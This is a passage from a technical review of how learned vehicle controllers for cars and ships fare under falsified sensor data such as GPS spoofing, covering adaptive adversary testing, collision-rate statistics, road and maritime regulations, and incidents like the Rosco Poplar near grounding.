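Tseng and colleagues' win rates at Go are weak evidence of how often a car would crash. In Go, both players see the true board and the attacker makes only legal moves, so the attacker is more like a hostile driver than someone who falsifies sensor data. Tseng and colleagues could also query the program's network as often as they liked, which an outsider may be unable to do with a car's policy. Their results do show that a test against an earlier attack can be no guide to performance against a new one, even for a program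 with superhuman skill.

Other games give similar results. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) compares two versions of a program that plays competitive Pokémon. The two were almost even when they played each other, with one winning 51.7 per cent of 2,048 games, but an opponent that knew each version's strategy beat one 83.6 per cent of the time and the other 49.6 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a different two-player game, freshly trained opponents won about 94 per cent of games against policies from league training, in which a policy trains against a pool of other policies.

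*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* describes eight rounds of attack and defence on the Autoware driving software in a simulator. New attacks defeated earlier defences, later defences recovered some of the loss, and some failures remained at the end. The experiment ran only once, on a 60-metre route, so it shows that the cycle also occurs in driving software but not how often attacks or defences would win.

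An adaptive test of a driving policy should therefore freeze the complete system, including any detector or safety filter, and train a new adversary against it. If the system has a detector, the test should reward the adversary for collisions that happen before an alarm could prevent them. If the defence adds random noise, the adversary has to train over many samples of that noise. Several adversaries with different starting points are better than one, because Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone trick only after they went back to an early version of the original adversary.

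Testers should also plot the collision rate against the amount of training the adversary has had. If the curve is still rising when training stops, the final figure is too low. Fan and colleagues tried a second, simpler attack on their left-turn policy, but measured how much it changed the policy's actions, not how many crashes it caused.

### How many runs are enough

A test with no collisions does not prove that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper limit:

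upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Collisions | Runs | 95% upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 2.35% |
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of runs has a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 runs without a crash. If eight teams each ran this test on such a policy, at least one would probably report no crashes.

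Test runs are often less independent than they look. Testing five trained networks 200 times each gives 1,000 runs but only five samples of the training process. If training produces a dangerous policy one time in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five networks has one. A company that installs one particular network should use most of its test runs on that network.

The limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. It bounds how often the policy would crash against the same attacker in similar traffic. A stronger attacker could cause crashes more often than the limit, however many runs the test includes.

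Crash rates on public roads are much lower, but they are not directly comparable. In December 2023, Waymo reported that its driverless cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over about 7 million miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers. A new system would have to drive about 7.3 million miles (3 ÷ 0.41) without an injury crash to support a claim that its rate is no higher than Waymo's. If a simulated left turn covers 50 metres, 500 turns cover less than 16 miles.

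Dividing simulated collisions by those 16 miles would be misleading. Every simulated episode contains a conflict with other traffic, whereas most real miles do not. The simulator also counts every contact, while the Waymo figure counts only crashes with injuries. A fairer conversion uses the number of such turns in ordinary driving:

collisions per million miles = turns per million miles × collision rate per turn

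If a car makes one unprotected left turn every five miles, it makes 200,000 in a million miles. An upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the collision rate per turn then allows up to 1,200 collisions. So 500 runs without a collision are far too few to show that a car is safe in normal traffic.

For results under attack, the formula needs a third factor, the share of turns at which an attack occurs. Past traffic data cannot give a reliable estimate of this share, because attackers choose when to act and may attack more often once a method is known to work. It is better to report the collision rate for a stated attacker and to state the frequency of attacks separately, as an uncertain assumption.

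### Evidence from physical vehicles

Demontis and colleagues found no defence tested on a real vehicle for a learned driving policy. They suggest cost as a reason, since a suitable car costs well over 20,000 dollars. Small robots are cheaper, but the attacks on the Duckietown platform also took place in simulation, with tests on the physical robot left for later. The one-tenth-scale rover in the dynamic-watermarking work was attacked with replayed data, but that experiment tested a detector, not a learned driving policy.

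Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) come closest to an exception in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained policies in simulation and ran them, without further training, on one-tenth-scale cars that exchange data by radio. During training, an extra network estimated the worst return that inaccurate observations could cause, and the simulator delayed the messages between cars. A control barrier function, the type of safety filter described in the previous section, checked every action.

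On two miniature highways with up to two obstacles, the cars with the full method had no collisions. Without the filter, they had one to three, depending on the number of obstacles. Cars with policies trained on random noise instead of realistic delays had two to five collisions.

These tests covered late messages and moved obstacles but did not include an attacker. The safety filter uses a wider margin to allow for delay, but it gets the positions of neighbouring cars from the same radio messages as the policy, so a false position could mislead both. Delays on the test track were 10 to 20 milliseconds, whereas Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 milliseconds in full-scale networks.

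The hardware results also need checking. The published table gives collision counts but not the number of runs, so readers cannot work out an upper limit on the collision rate. For every method and every number of obstacles, the collision count is also the same on both tracks. Separate experiments on tracks with different layouts would be unlikely to agree so exactly.

The simulated results, from 50 episodes per method, are easier to judge. The full method had no collisions with varying delays and two with a fixed delay. If two equally safe policies had two collisions between them, one policy would have both about half the time, so this difference means little. Without the safety filter there were 42 collisions, an increase too large to attribute to chance, which shows that the filter prevented most of the collisions.

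Small cars are also easier to stop. If a one-tenth-scale car drives at a tenth of the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in a hundredth of the distance. Relative to its size, it has ten times as much room to recover from an error as a full-size car.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The I-24 trial shows that learned controllers can run in dense public traffic. The controller described in the first section chose the car's acceleration directly, but Jang and colleagues put a more limited version on 100 Nissan Rogues in November 2022. It chose only the maximum speed and the following distance (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) for the car's factory cruise control. The cruise control still kept the distance, and a trained driver sat in every car.

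Simulation had already exposed serious faults. In the first version, the simulated cars learned to crash because crashing ended the run and the penalties. The team changed the reward and the observations until the crashes stopped.

The week on the road exposed different faults, none of which came from the neural network itself, which is a good reason to test the whole system. On Monday, five cars tried the learned controller, and the server that supplied target speeds sent only default values. Bad weather stopped the main fleet on Tuesday. On Wednesday, more than 80 cars used the controller. The server went offline for about ten minutes, and some eastbound cars registered as westbound, the only direction in which the controller was meant to run. On Thursday, the server responded slowly or not at all. On Friday, 100 cars ran with no problems recorded.

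Traffic close behind the controlled cars varied less in speed and used less fuel than traffic further back. Jang and colleagues compared traffic at different distances because they could not observe how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. They call the findings preliminary, since further analysis of the very large dataset could change them.

The trial did not test attacks, but the published design suggests where they might matter. For comfort, the software limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. This prevents sudden jumps but not gradual changes, because the permitted range moves with the car. If the policy followed a false target speed, the setting could fall step by step to the fixed minimum of 20 mph, which on a motorway could cause the kind of jam the controller was meant to prevent.

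The cars used satellite positions to decide whether they were travelling west, but in stationary traffic ordinary GPS noise sometimes made them decide wrongly. The final version compared each position with a map and took a vote among the last ten comparisons. This corrects occasional random errors, but it would not correct ten consistent false positions.

### What the rules for road vehicles require

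No rule in force for road vehicles sets a pass mark for a learned policy under attack. The rules divide the problem between security and safety, and false sensor data that mislead a neural network belong partly to each. (Ships come under different rules.)

A manufacturer following the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 identifies what an attacker could target, scores the risk and manages it throughout the vehicle's life. Demontis and colleagues find that the standard gives essential guidance on identifying threats but does not cover those specific to AI. A team could follow it and list "false radar reading" as a threat without measuring how the policy responds to one.

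Countries that apply UN Regulation 155 approve a new type of vehicle only if the manufacturer meets the regulation's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, test its protections before approval, and watch for attacks on vehicles already sold. The listed threats include spoofed messages, such as those used in satellite navigation or within a platoon, so the regulation covers several of the attack channels studied in this field. It does not specify how strong an attack the tests should use or how many collisions are acceptable.

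ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the quality of training data, the validation of models and how they fail. According to Demontis and colleagues, the standard mostly concerns unintended failures, such as those caused by traffic that differs from the training data, and it contains no threat model. It covers random noise and changed traffic, but not an adversary that searches for the worst error.

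The EU AI Act addresses attacks most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Most of the Act does not apply directly to motor vehicles, which have their own approval law, but the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under that law. Demontis and colleagues note that the technical standards to support the Act are still in development.

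A manufacturer can connect the two sides without waiting for a new standard. Suppose the security analysis finds that an attacker could lengthen the measured gap by up to 10 metres for seven seconds. The test team can train its adversary within those limits, then report in the safety case the resulting collision rate, its upper limit and how much computing power the adversary had. If a later analysis finds that the error could reach 14 metres, the team has to repeat the test, because the left-turn results showed that protection can disappear quickly beyond the bound used in training.

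## What changes when the vehicle is a ship

A threat model for a car needs changes before it fits a ship. Ships carry many of the same sensors as cars, including satellite receivers, radar and cameras, but several of a ship's instruments often take their position from a single satellite receiver. A ship also responds over minutes, cannot stop quickly, and moves with the wind and current even when its engine is off.

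The incidents below all happened to crewed ships, and none involved a learned controller. They show which false data reach a ship's bridge, but not how a trained policy would respond to them.

### One receiver behind many displays

In May 2022, the 225-metre bulk carrier Rosco Poplar was passing through the Great Barrier Reef at night with a pilot on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024) describes how one faulty GPS unit misled everyone on the bridge. The ship had three GPS units, but a selector switch sent the position from only one to both electronic chart displays, both radars and the AIS unit, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The pilot's tablet took its position from the AIS unit. When the selected GPS unit began to give false positions, every display showed the same false position. No alarm sounded,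 because the GPS unit kept reporting that its accuracy was good.

The crew checked the position, but with the same false data. The pilot compared the chart displays with the tablet. The second mate used the range and bearing of a navigation light, but took both from the electronic chart, which had calculated them from the false position. The ship passed less than 200 metres from a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres. The light itself, which shows red towards unsafe water, finally alerted the pilot. By then the reported position was wrong by 1,704 metres.

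The bureau considers an antenna fault the likely cause, and no other ship in the area reported an error. But a false satellite signal would spread through the ship's instruments in the same way, so an attacker would only need to spoof one receiver to affect all five.

The table sets out the threat model for a ship by channel. It describes typical equipment, and the wiring differs from ship to ship.

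| Channel | Possible false data | Dependence on GNSS (satellite navigation) | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS | False position, speed or time | Complete | Radar or visual bearings of charted objects |
| AIS | Ships in the wrong place, invented or missing ships | Own and other ships' positions both come from it | Radar, camera |
| Radar | False, missing or displaced echoes | None for the echoes, but the chart and AIS symbols drawn over them need a position | Second radar, camera |
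| Camera | Missed or misread ships, lights and buoys | Only for placing an object on the chart | Radar |
| Lidar | Ghost or missing objects near the ship | Only for placing an object on the chart | Radar, camera |
| Compass | Wrong heading | Slight for a gyrocompass, complete for a satellite compass | Magnetic compass, bearings of charted objects |
| Electronic chart | Ship drawn in the wrong place, altered chart data | Usually complete for the ship's position | Radar, measured depth |
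| Shore link | False, late or missing commands | Some satellite terminals and clocks use it | Second link of another type |

In January 2026, the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation published a report on interference that drew on more than 100 experts and 300 captains, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. It found that radar, radios, clocks and satellite communications on many ships depend needlessly on satellite navigation signals, according to Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn*. A remote operator might therefore lose contact with a ship just when the ship loses track of its position.

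Comparing AIS with radar is a useful check, but it has a blind spot. AIS gives another ship's position on the globe, and the display subtracts the ship's own position to show where the other ship lies:

apparent relative position = true relative position + (other ship's error − own error)

Radar measures the relative position directly. On Rosco Poplar, more than half an hour before the near grounding, the AIS symbol of a ship ahead had already separated from its radar echo at 02:34. Software that compared the two could have raised an alarm then. But if interference shifts both ships' reported positions by the same distance in the same direction, the errors cancel and the symbol stays on the echo. If it puts both ships at one false point, the comparison detects the error, because AIS shows no distance between them while radar shows them miles apart.

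### Interference observed at sea

The largest survey so far, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, 2026), analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The team looked for three signs of a false position: a jump of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track, a speed above 60 knots, or a position on land. An episode began when at least 70 per cent of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window showed one of these signs, and ended after two hours without any. They then searched for places where several ships' episodes coincided, since a faulty transmitter or a captain who falsifies AIS affects only one ship.

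They found 31 persistent zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. The zones include parts of the Black Sea, the Baltic, the eastern Mediterranean, the Red Sea and the seas off China. Independent reports of spoofing match 13 of the zones. The affected ships in a typical zone came from 30 flag states, so their crews are unlikely to have coordinated a deception. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged at most 1 per cent of vessels.

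The number of ships counted as affected depends heavily on the threshold. The strict test flagged 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7 per cent, with a total of 31,328 hours of implausible movement. In the Gulf of Mexico's peak month, the strict test flagged 13 vessels, but 1,196 had at least one suspicious report. The typical episode lasted 40 minutes, though the method discards episodes shorter than 30 minutes.

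Raymaker and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their method misses attacks on single ships and shifts of less than 5 kilometres. It also cannot detect a false position that drifts slowly, since such a track looks like an ordinary voyage. The survey is strong evidence that crude, large-scale spoofing is common, but it does not measure how common subtle spoofing is. A ship's own computer could easily detect a jump of several kilometres and reject the position as unreliable, but it would still have to navigate without it.

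Comparing GPS with other satellite systems, such as Europe's Galileo, may not restore the position. Researchers in the Baltic, quoted by GeoGarage (2025), observed that real interference usually falsifies GPS and jams the other systems, which leaves the receiver with nothing to compare GPS against. The software can still be designed to treat the sudden loss of the other systems as a warning.

An attack at sea can also last far longer than one at the roadside. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a transmitter on land can reach ships 26 to 64 kilometres away, depending on the height of the two antennas. A ship travelling at 15 knots through the middle of a zone with a 50-kilometre radius stays in range for 3.6 hours, whereas the car in the lidar experiment was in range for 6.6 seconds.

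### Accidents and their causes

Official investigators have established the role of GPS failure in two of the cases below, Rosco Poplar and the ferry Marco Polo, and neither is a known attack. Marco Polo ran aground off southern Sweden in October 2023. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) attributes the grounding to inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of the GPS signal, and to the crew's reliance on one method of navigation.

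The evidence for deliberate interference is weaker. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports a ship-tracking company's conclusion that false signals had misled the crew. The article calls this jamming, but sending false signals is spoofing. *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (Inside GNSS) reports that the ship's operator has not publicly confirmed the cause. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks at the same location in January 2025. That makes spoofing the most plausible explanation, though it does not show what the crew saw or did.

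| Ship | Event | Role of satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Rosco Poplar, May 2022 | Near grounding | Confirmed false position, probably an antenna fault |
| Marco Polo, October 2023 | Groundings and oil spill | Confirmed loss of GPS signal |
| Meghna Princess, December 2024 | Grounding | Suspected interference |
| MSC Antonia, May 2025 | Grounding | Suspected spoofing |
| Adalynn and Front Eagle, June 2025 | Collision | Suspected interference |

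The last three rows come from a list in GeoGarage (2026) and cover two groundings, one of them in 2024, and one collision. For 2025 alone, the Royal Institute of Navigation counted "at least two" publicly reported collisions and groundings linked to interference.

Raymaker and colleagues detected persistent spoofing around the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 war. In October 2025, UKMTO (2025), a British service that warns merchant ships of threats, reported a marked increase in anomalous speeds near the strait and passed on advice not to rely solely on electronic navigation or autopilots. The war then brought widespread GPS interference across the Persian Gulf, and commercial traffic through the strait almost stopped.

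By May 2026, the war had left 38 merchant ships attacked, at least 11 seafarers dead and more than 1,500 vessels stranded, according to a resolution in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The resolution concerns drones, missiles and sea mines, and its figures do not separate out any harm from false positions, so they do not measure the effect of the interference described above.

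### How long a ship carries an error

The car-following model's memory window for past readings, 6.6 seconds for a car that responds in one second, is roughly 6.9 times the vehicle's response time. For a ship with an assumed response time of 100 seconds and one reading per second,

n = log(0.001) ÷ log(1 − 1 ÷ 100) = 688 steps, or 11.5 minutes.

Published details of Rosco Poplar allow a rough check of that assumption. At constant thrust, a ship's speed responds in about the time its engine would take to supply the energy of its motion. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau gives a deadweight (the load the ship can carry) of 82,331 tonnes, a service speed of 14.5 knots, or 7.46 metres per second, and an engine power of 9,373 kilowatts. The response time is then

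½ × 82,331,000 × 7.46² ÷ 9,373,000 = 244 seconds.

This leaves out the weight of the hull and the losses at the propeller, which would lengthen the time, and the extra thrust a propeller gives as the ship slows, which would shorten it.

| Vehicle | Response time | Readings | Memory window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the 2018 model | 1 s | 10 per second | 66 steps, 6.6 seconds |
| Ship, assumed | 100 s | 1 per second | 688 steps, 11.5 minutes |
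| Loaded bulk carrier, estimated | 244 s | 1 per second | About 1,680 steps, 28 minutes |

100 seconds is probably too short for the speed of a large loaded ship. Heading usually responds faster than speed, and an empty ship usually responds faster than a full one. A designer needs separate figures for heading and speed, both empty and loaded, measured in trials of that ship.

Training runs have to be long enough to cover a ship's slow response. The I-24 controller trained in runs of 50 seconds, too short for a large ship to finish responding to a single command. The discount factor also matters more. With a decision every second and a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty for running aground in 15 minutes keeps 41 per cent of its value. At 0.99 it keeps about a hundredth of one per cent, so it has almost no effect on the policy until it is too late to turn. Deciding every ten seconds instead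 would shorten the sequence and make a moderate discount factor workable.

A ship's position, like the gap between two cars, never recovers by itself. If the controller keeps the reported position on the route, a false drift of 0.5 metres per second puts the ship 300 metres off its route after ten minutes. Real errors can grow this fast. Rosco Poplar's reported position was correct at 02:18, but 53 minutes later the error was 1,704 metres. It grew by an average of 0.54 metres each second, which is less than the ordinary noise of many receivers.

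### A false drift looks like a current

A car's wheels measure its movement over the ground, but a ship's compass and many of its speed sensors measure its movement through water that is itself moving. A false sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second in the satellite position therefore looks like a current of about one knot. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) note that deceptive drifts often resemble the effects of current or wind, and cite earlier demonstrations in which attackers led ships off course without setting off an alarm.

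At 7.5 metres per second, a controller corrects for such a current by steering about 4 degrees to one side. That would look normal in Rosco Poplar's channel, where tidal streams can exceed 5 knots. A motion model that estimates the current from the satellite position will mistake the attack for current, and its residuals will return to normal. To distinguish the attack from a real current, the ship needs a measurement relative to the seabed or the shore, such as a radar range to a charted rock. A tidal forecast helps only if its error is smaller than the drift.

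Wind and current also affect training. A policy trained in calm water might treat any sideways movement as an attack, while one trained in strong currents might learn to accept a false drift. The simulator therefore has to include both real and false drift, sometimes together, and give the policy at least one observation that distinguishes them.

As with a car, a perturbation bound for a ship should limit how fast the error grows as well as its size. If a policy receives the ship's distance from the route divided by 1,000 metres, a bound of ε = 0.05 permits an error of 50 metres. An error that grows by 0.5 metres per second exceeds this limit after 100 seconds. A more realistic threat model might allow a drift of up to 1 metre per second for an hour, and treat jumps of several kilometres, frozen positions and complete loss of signal as separate events.

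### Rewards and the collision rules

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, assign roles according to how two ships meet. When two ships under engine power meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When they cross, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other ship normally keeps its course and speed. A reward that penalises only collisions would allow a policy to pass safely in a way that confuses the other crew, so training also needs penalties for breaking the rules.

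Some of the COLREGs are hard to express as formulas. Ships must act in "ample time", proceed at a "safe speed" and follow good seamanship, and they may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Programmers have to turn these requirements into distances, times and angles, and they may choose different values. A policy's score for following the COLREGs depends on those choices.

The roles also make small errors matter more. If AIS puts another ship 300 metres to one side of its true position, its bearing at two nautical miles changes by 4.6 degrees. A ship crossing from almost straight ahead can then appear on the starboard bow instead of the port bow, which reverses which ship gives way. Certified bounds are weakest at such a boundary, where two actions are nearly tied.

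The smoothness penalty from adversarial training also suits ships poorly, because the COLREGs favour one course change large enough for the other ship to notice over a series of small ones. A policy that blends "turn" and "hold course" near the boundary may change its action smoothly and still break the rule. Assigning the ship's role from radar and keeping it until the ships are clear of each other would reduce the conflict, but a wrong first assignment would then persist.

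The adversary's reward must change too. The left-turn studies rewarded speed, but a delay of a few minutes matters little on a voyage. A ship's attackers may want it to run aground, or to enter another country's waters without hitting anything. An adversary rewarded only for collisions would not learn to cause either, so each goal needs its own training and test.

### When stopping is not a fallback

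A car travelling at 15 metres per second can stop in about 15 metres. The IMO's standards for ship manoeuvrability normally allow a large ship up to 15 times its length to stop from near full speed with the engine in full reverse. For a ship of Rosco Poplar's length, that is 3.4 kilometres. Slowing evenly to a stop from 7.46 metres per second over that distance would take 15 minutes. A particular ship may stop much sooner, especially when it is empty.

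A stopped ship is not necessarily safe, because a one-knot current carries it 1.85 kilometres in an hour. Slowing down gives more time to react and shortens the stopping distance, but it also weakens the rudder, which needs water flowing past it, and increases the effect of the current. A cross-current of 0.5 metres per second pushes the ship's track 11 degrees off its heading when the ship travels at 2.5 metres per second, compared with 4 degrees at 7.5 metres per second.

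The best fallback depends on where the ship is. In open water, it can hold a steady heading at reduced speed and use radar to avoid other vessels. In shallow water with room to swing, it may be able to anchor. In a narrow channel, it may have to continue on radar and visual marks, because turning around or stopping would be more dangerous. Designers have to prepare these options for each part of the route, because if the policy detects the problem only near a reef, the ship may have no options left.

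The grounding of the ferry Marco Polo shows what can happen when a ship does not enter a fallback. The ferry hit one shoal at 05:13 and another 11 minutes later. The crew had not realised that the ship had run aground. The positions in the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's report are about 3.3 nautical miles apart, so the ship averaged 18 knots, its normal service speed, between them. An automatic system would also need sensors that detect contact with the seabed, and a rule that stops it from resuming the voyage.

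Widening the safety filter's margin offers limited help. In the road example, a margin of 10 metres covered the error in the measured distance. Rosco Poplar's position error of 1,704 metres was larger than the ship's normal clearance from the reef, and the route is only about 1,850 metres wide at its narrowest. A margin that covered the error would have left no permitted path through. The filter has to use a position that doesn't contain the same error.

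### Navigating without satellites

Near land, radar can supply such a position. *Radar map-matching* compares the echoes from the coast, islands and fixed marks with the chart:

1. Measure the range and bearing of each echo from the ship.
2. Use the compass heading to turn the radar picture so that north is up.
3. Slide the picture over the chart until the echoes line up with charted features.
4. Read off the ship's position, and compare it with the satellite position.

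The Australian Transport Safety Bureau later used essentially this method to reconstruct Rosco Poplar's true track, laying the ship's recorded radar images over a chart. The information that would have exposed the false position was available on board throughout.

A compass error of 1 degree displaces an echo 5 kilometres away by about 87 metres. That accuracy is poor for docking but easily good enough to detect a position error of 1.7 kilometres. The method works less well along a straight, featureless coast, where the radar picture fits equally well at many points. Rain or other ships can also be mistaken for land. Out at sea there may be nothing to match, though an error of 300 metres rarely matters there. The search must start from a position estimate that is independent of the satellite signal. If the software looks for a match only near the reported satellite position, a false position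 can lead it to the wrong stretch of coast.

Where the radar finds nothing to match, a ship can estimate its position from its last trusted fix, its heading and its speed through the water. This is *dead reckoning*, the ship's version of a virtual sensor. An unknown current of one knot makes the estimate wrong by about 300 metres after ten minutes, the same as the false drift. Dead reckoning can therefore bridge a short gap or expose a sudden jump, but it cannot rule out a slow attack.

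Other backups use different radio signals. BIMCO, a shipping association, has presented systems that draw on communications satellites in low orbit, whose stronger signals are harder to jam. RNTF, which campaigns for such backups, reports in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) that Britain is urging the IMO to approve eLoran, a navigation system with transmitters on land. Either system would add independence only if its position reached the controller by a separate path. Rosco Poplar had two spare GPS units, but its selector switch kept them out of the comparison. Technicians later rewired the ship so that different instruments could use different units.

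### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. The IMO planned to set up a working group in December 2026 on how to collect experience with the code. It also planned to work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

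The code applies to individual functions even when a crew is on board. Autonomous ships have no privileges over other ships and must follow the COLREGs. A human master, on board or ashore, stays responsible for the ship at all times and must be able to intervene. Designers define the conditions in which the ship can operate safely and *fallback states* for when it leaves them. Depending on the risk, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

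Several provisions apply to false data. The risk assessment should cover foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. A false satellite position is one such event. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers. The test plan should include incorrect and unexpected inputs, and simulation should not replace full-scale tests. If an intruder compromises the remote operations centre, the ship should be able to cut the connection safely, then enter a fallback state or pass control elsewhere. Messages between ship and shore should come from authenticated sources, but this does not help with civilian GPS, which typically has no authentication.

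Under the code, software should also be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, which is a demanding standard for a neural network. But the chapters on software, security and navigation don't specify how strong an attack to test against or what collision rate is acceptable. The benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship. That leaves room for weak designs, since the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that Rosco Poplar's equipment may have met the IMO's standard for backups even though one receiver fed everything.

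Changing the radio system will not solve the problem either. In May 2026, the IMO also approved amendments that allow a newer data exchange system, VDES, as an alternative to AIS. They are due to enter into force in January 2028. VDES can carry more data than AIS, but it will still broadcast a false position if the ship's receiver has computed one.

### Cyber rules for new ships

The MASS Code refers designers to two rules from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify most of the world's merchant ships. Unlike the code, these rules are already compulsory for many ships contracted for construction since July 2024.

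Rule E26 covers the ship as a whole. The shipyard and owner must list the computer systems on board, divide the networks into protected zones, control access, detect incidents, and plan how to respond and recover. Rule E27 applies to individual systems and their suppliers, and covers areas such as user accounts, malware protection, secure communication and restoring systems from backup.

These measures make it harder to alter a policy's software, send false commands over the ship's network or take over the shore link. Spoofing bypasses them because the false signal enters through the antenna, and the receiver then passes on the false position over an authorised connection. A ship can therefore comply with both rules and still steer by a false position, unless it also checks that position against radar, depth or another source the attacker cannot reach.

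## Robust learned controllers for ships in simulation and on the water

Since the rules for ships set no standard for resisting false data, designers must rely on experiments. Most researchers have disturbed their simulated ships with random noise, changes to the vessel or difficult traffic. Of the learned controllers described below, only one received falsified sensor data.

### How a collision-avoidance policy is built

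A ship's policy usually takes as input the ship's speed and rate of turn, its distance from the planned route, and the distance or position of nearby objects, and outputs a rudder angle or a change in thrust. In an early example, *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), Meyer, Robinson and colleagues used PPO to steer a simulated vessel along a path past stationary obstacles, which it detected with several rangefinders. The policy succeeded in 84 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how the reward weighted staying on the path against keeping clear of obstacles.

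*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added the collision rules (COLREGs) and tested the policy in scenarios rebuilt from real terrain and ship traffic. PPO is still a common choice. In work published in January 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues used it to train several ships together to avoid one another under the COLREGs.

Other teams use *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), which trains a Q-network alongside the policy and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher estimated Q. DDPG suits rudders and engines, which can be set to any value within a range.

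The reward that Lin, Szenher and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control*, gave to small simulated boats shows how the collision rules enter training. At each step,

reward = metres gained towards the goal − 0.1 + 10 (on reaching the goal) − 5 (for a collision) − 0.1 × (further turn to starboard that the rules require, in radians)

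The last term applies only when the boat meets another head-on or has to give way in a crossing. A boat that points 90 degrees away from the required course for ten steps loses 1.6 points, while a 40-metre trip earns 40 points for progress alone. A reward like this encourages compliance with the rules but cannot guarantee it. Lin and colleagues kept the penalty small because they wanted a policy that would depart from the rules when buoys or several boats made compliance unsafe.

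### Noisy lidar

Rain, fog and spray disturb lidar at sea. In *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships* (2024), Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris tested how much noise a policy can tolerate. They trained DDPG policies to steer a simulated container ship along a straight route past one stationary obstacle, and added a random error to every lidar distance. The error variance differed between training runs and went up to 25 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 metres. One policy received the variance as an extra input and another did not.

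With the variance as an input, the policy stayed within its limits up to a variance of 58 square metres, 132 per cent above the highest value in training. Without that input, it broke a limit at 44 square metres, 76 per cent above. These percentages make the margins look larger than they are because variance is a squared quantity. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, was 7.6 metres in the first case and 6.6 metres in the second, or 52 and 33 per cent above the training maximum of 5 metres.

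The two policies also failed in different ways. The policy with the extra input strayed too far from its route before it reached the obstacle, but it kept clear of the obstacle. Its clearance grew with the noise, from about 40 metres with none to 64 metres at a variance of 60. The policy without the input stayed on its route but came too close to the obstacle. For a ship, leaving the route by half its width is usually the less serious fault, so comparing 132 with 76 understates the value of the extra input.

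In *Towards robust deep reinforcement learning agent for the path following*, Lee and Kim (2025) deliberately gave the policy false values for the variance. They measured how far the ship strayed from its route and allowed at most 12.7 metres, half the ship's width.

| Variance given to the policy | Highest true variance within the limit | Typical lidar error at that point |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 53 m² | 7 m |
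| Always 53 m² | 191 m² | 14 m |
| Always 25 m² | 784 m² | 28 m |
| Always 0 | 1,442 m² | 38 m |

The variance in the last row is 5,668 per cent beyond the trained maximum, compared with 112 per cent when the policy received the true value. In the second row, where the input stayed at 53, the policy coped with a true variance of 191, yet it failed just above 53 when the input was correct. So the failure came mainly from an input well outside the training range, and much less from the noise in the distances. Capping the input at 25, the highest value in training, might keep the ship on its route without removing all of the policy's caution.

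Setting the variance input to zero is riskier than the 5,668 per cent figure suggests, because Lee and Kim measured only the distance from the route. In the 2024 experiments, the policy made smaller evasive turns when this input was zero, even when the lidar was noisy. The setting that keeps the ship closest to its route may therefore also bring it closest to an obstacle.

Both studies appear to use the same trained policy, since the training range is identical and training stopped at episode 5,820 in both. If so, the limits of 58 and 53 square metres are two measurements of the same quantity, and differences of 20 percentage points between such results mean little.

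The variance input gives an attacker another target. On a real ship, software would have to estimate the variance from the readings, and an attacker who made the noise look small could make the ship pass closer to obstacles. An attacker could also add 20 metres to every distance. A constant error has no variance, so the input would give no warning. Neither study tested such an attack. Choi presented a policy that received random errors in other ships' positions, speeds and headings and outperformed traditional methods in simulation, but it was not tested against such an attack either.

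### A heavier vessel, wind and waves

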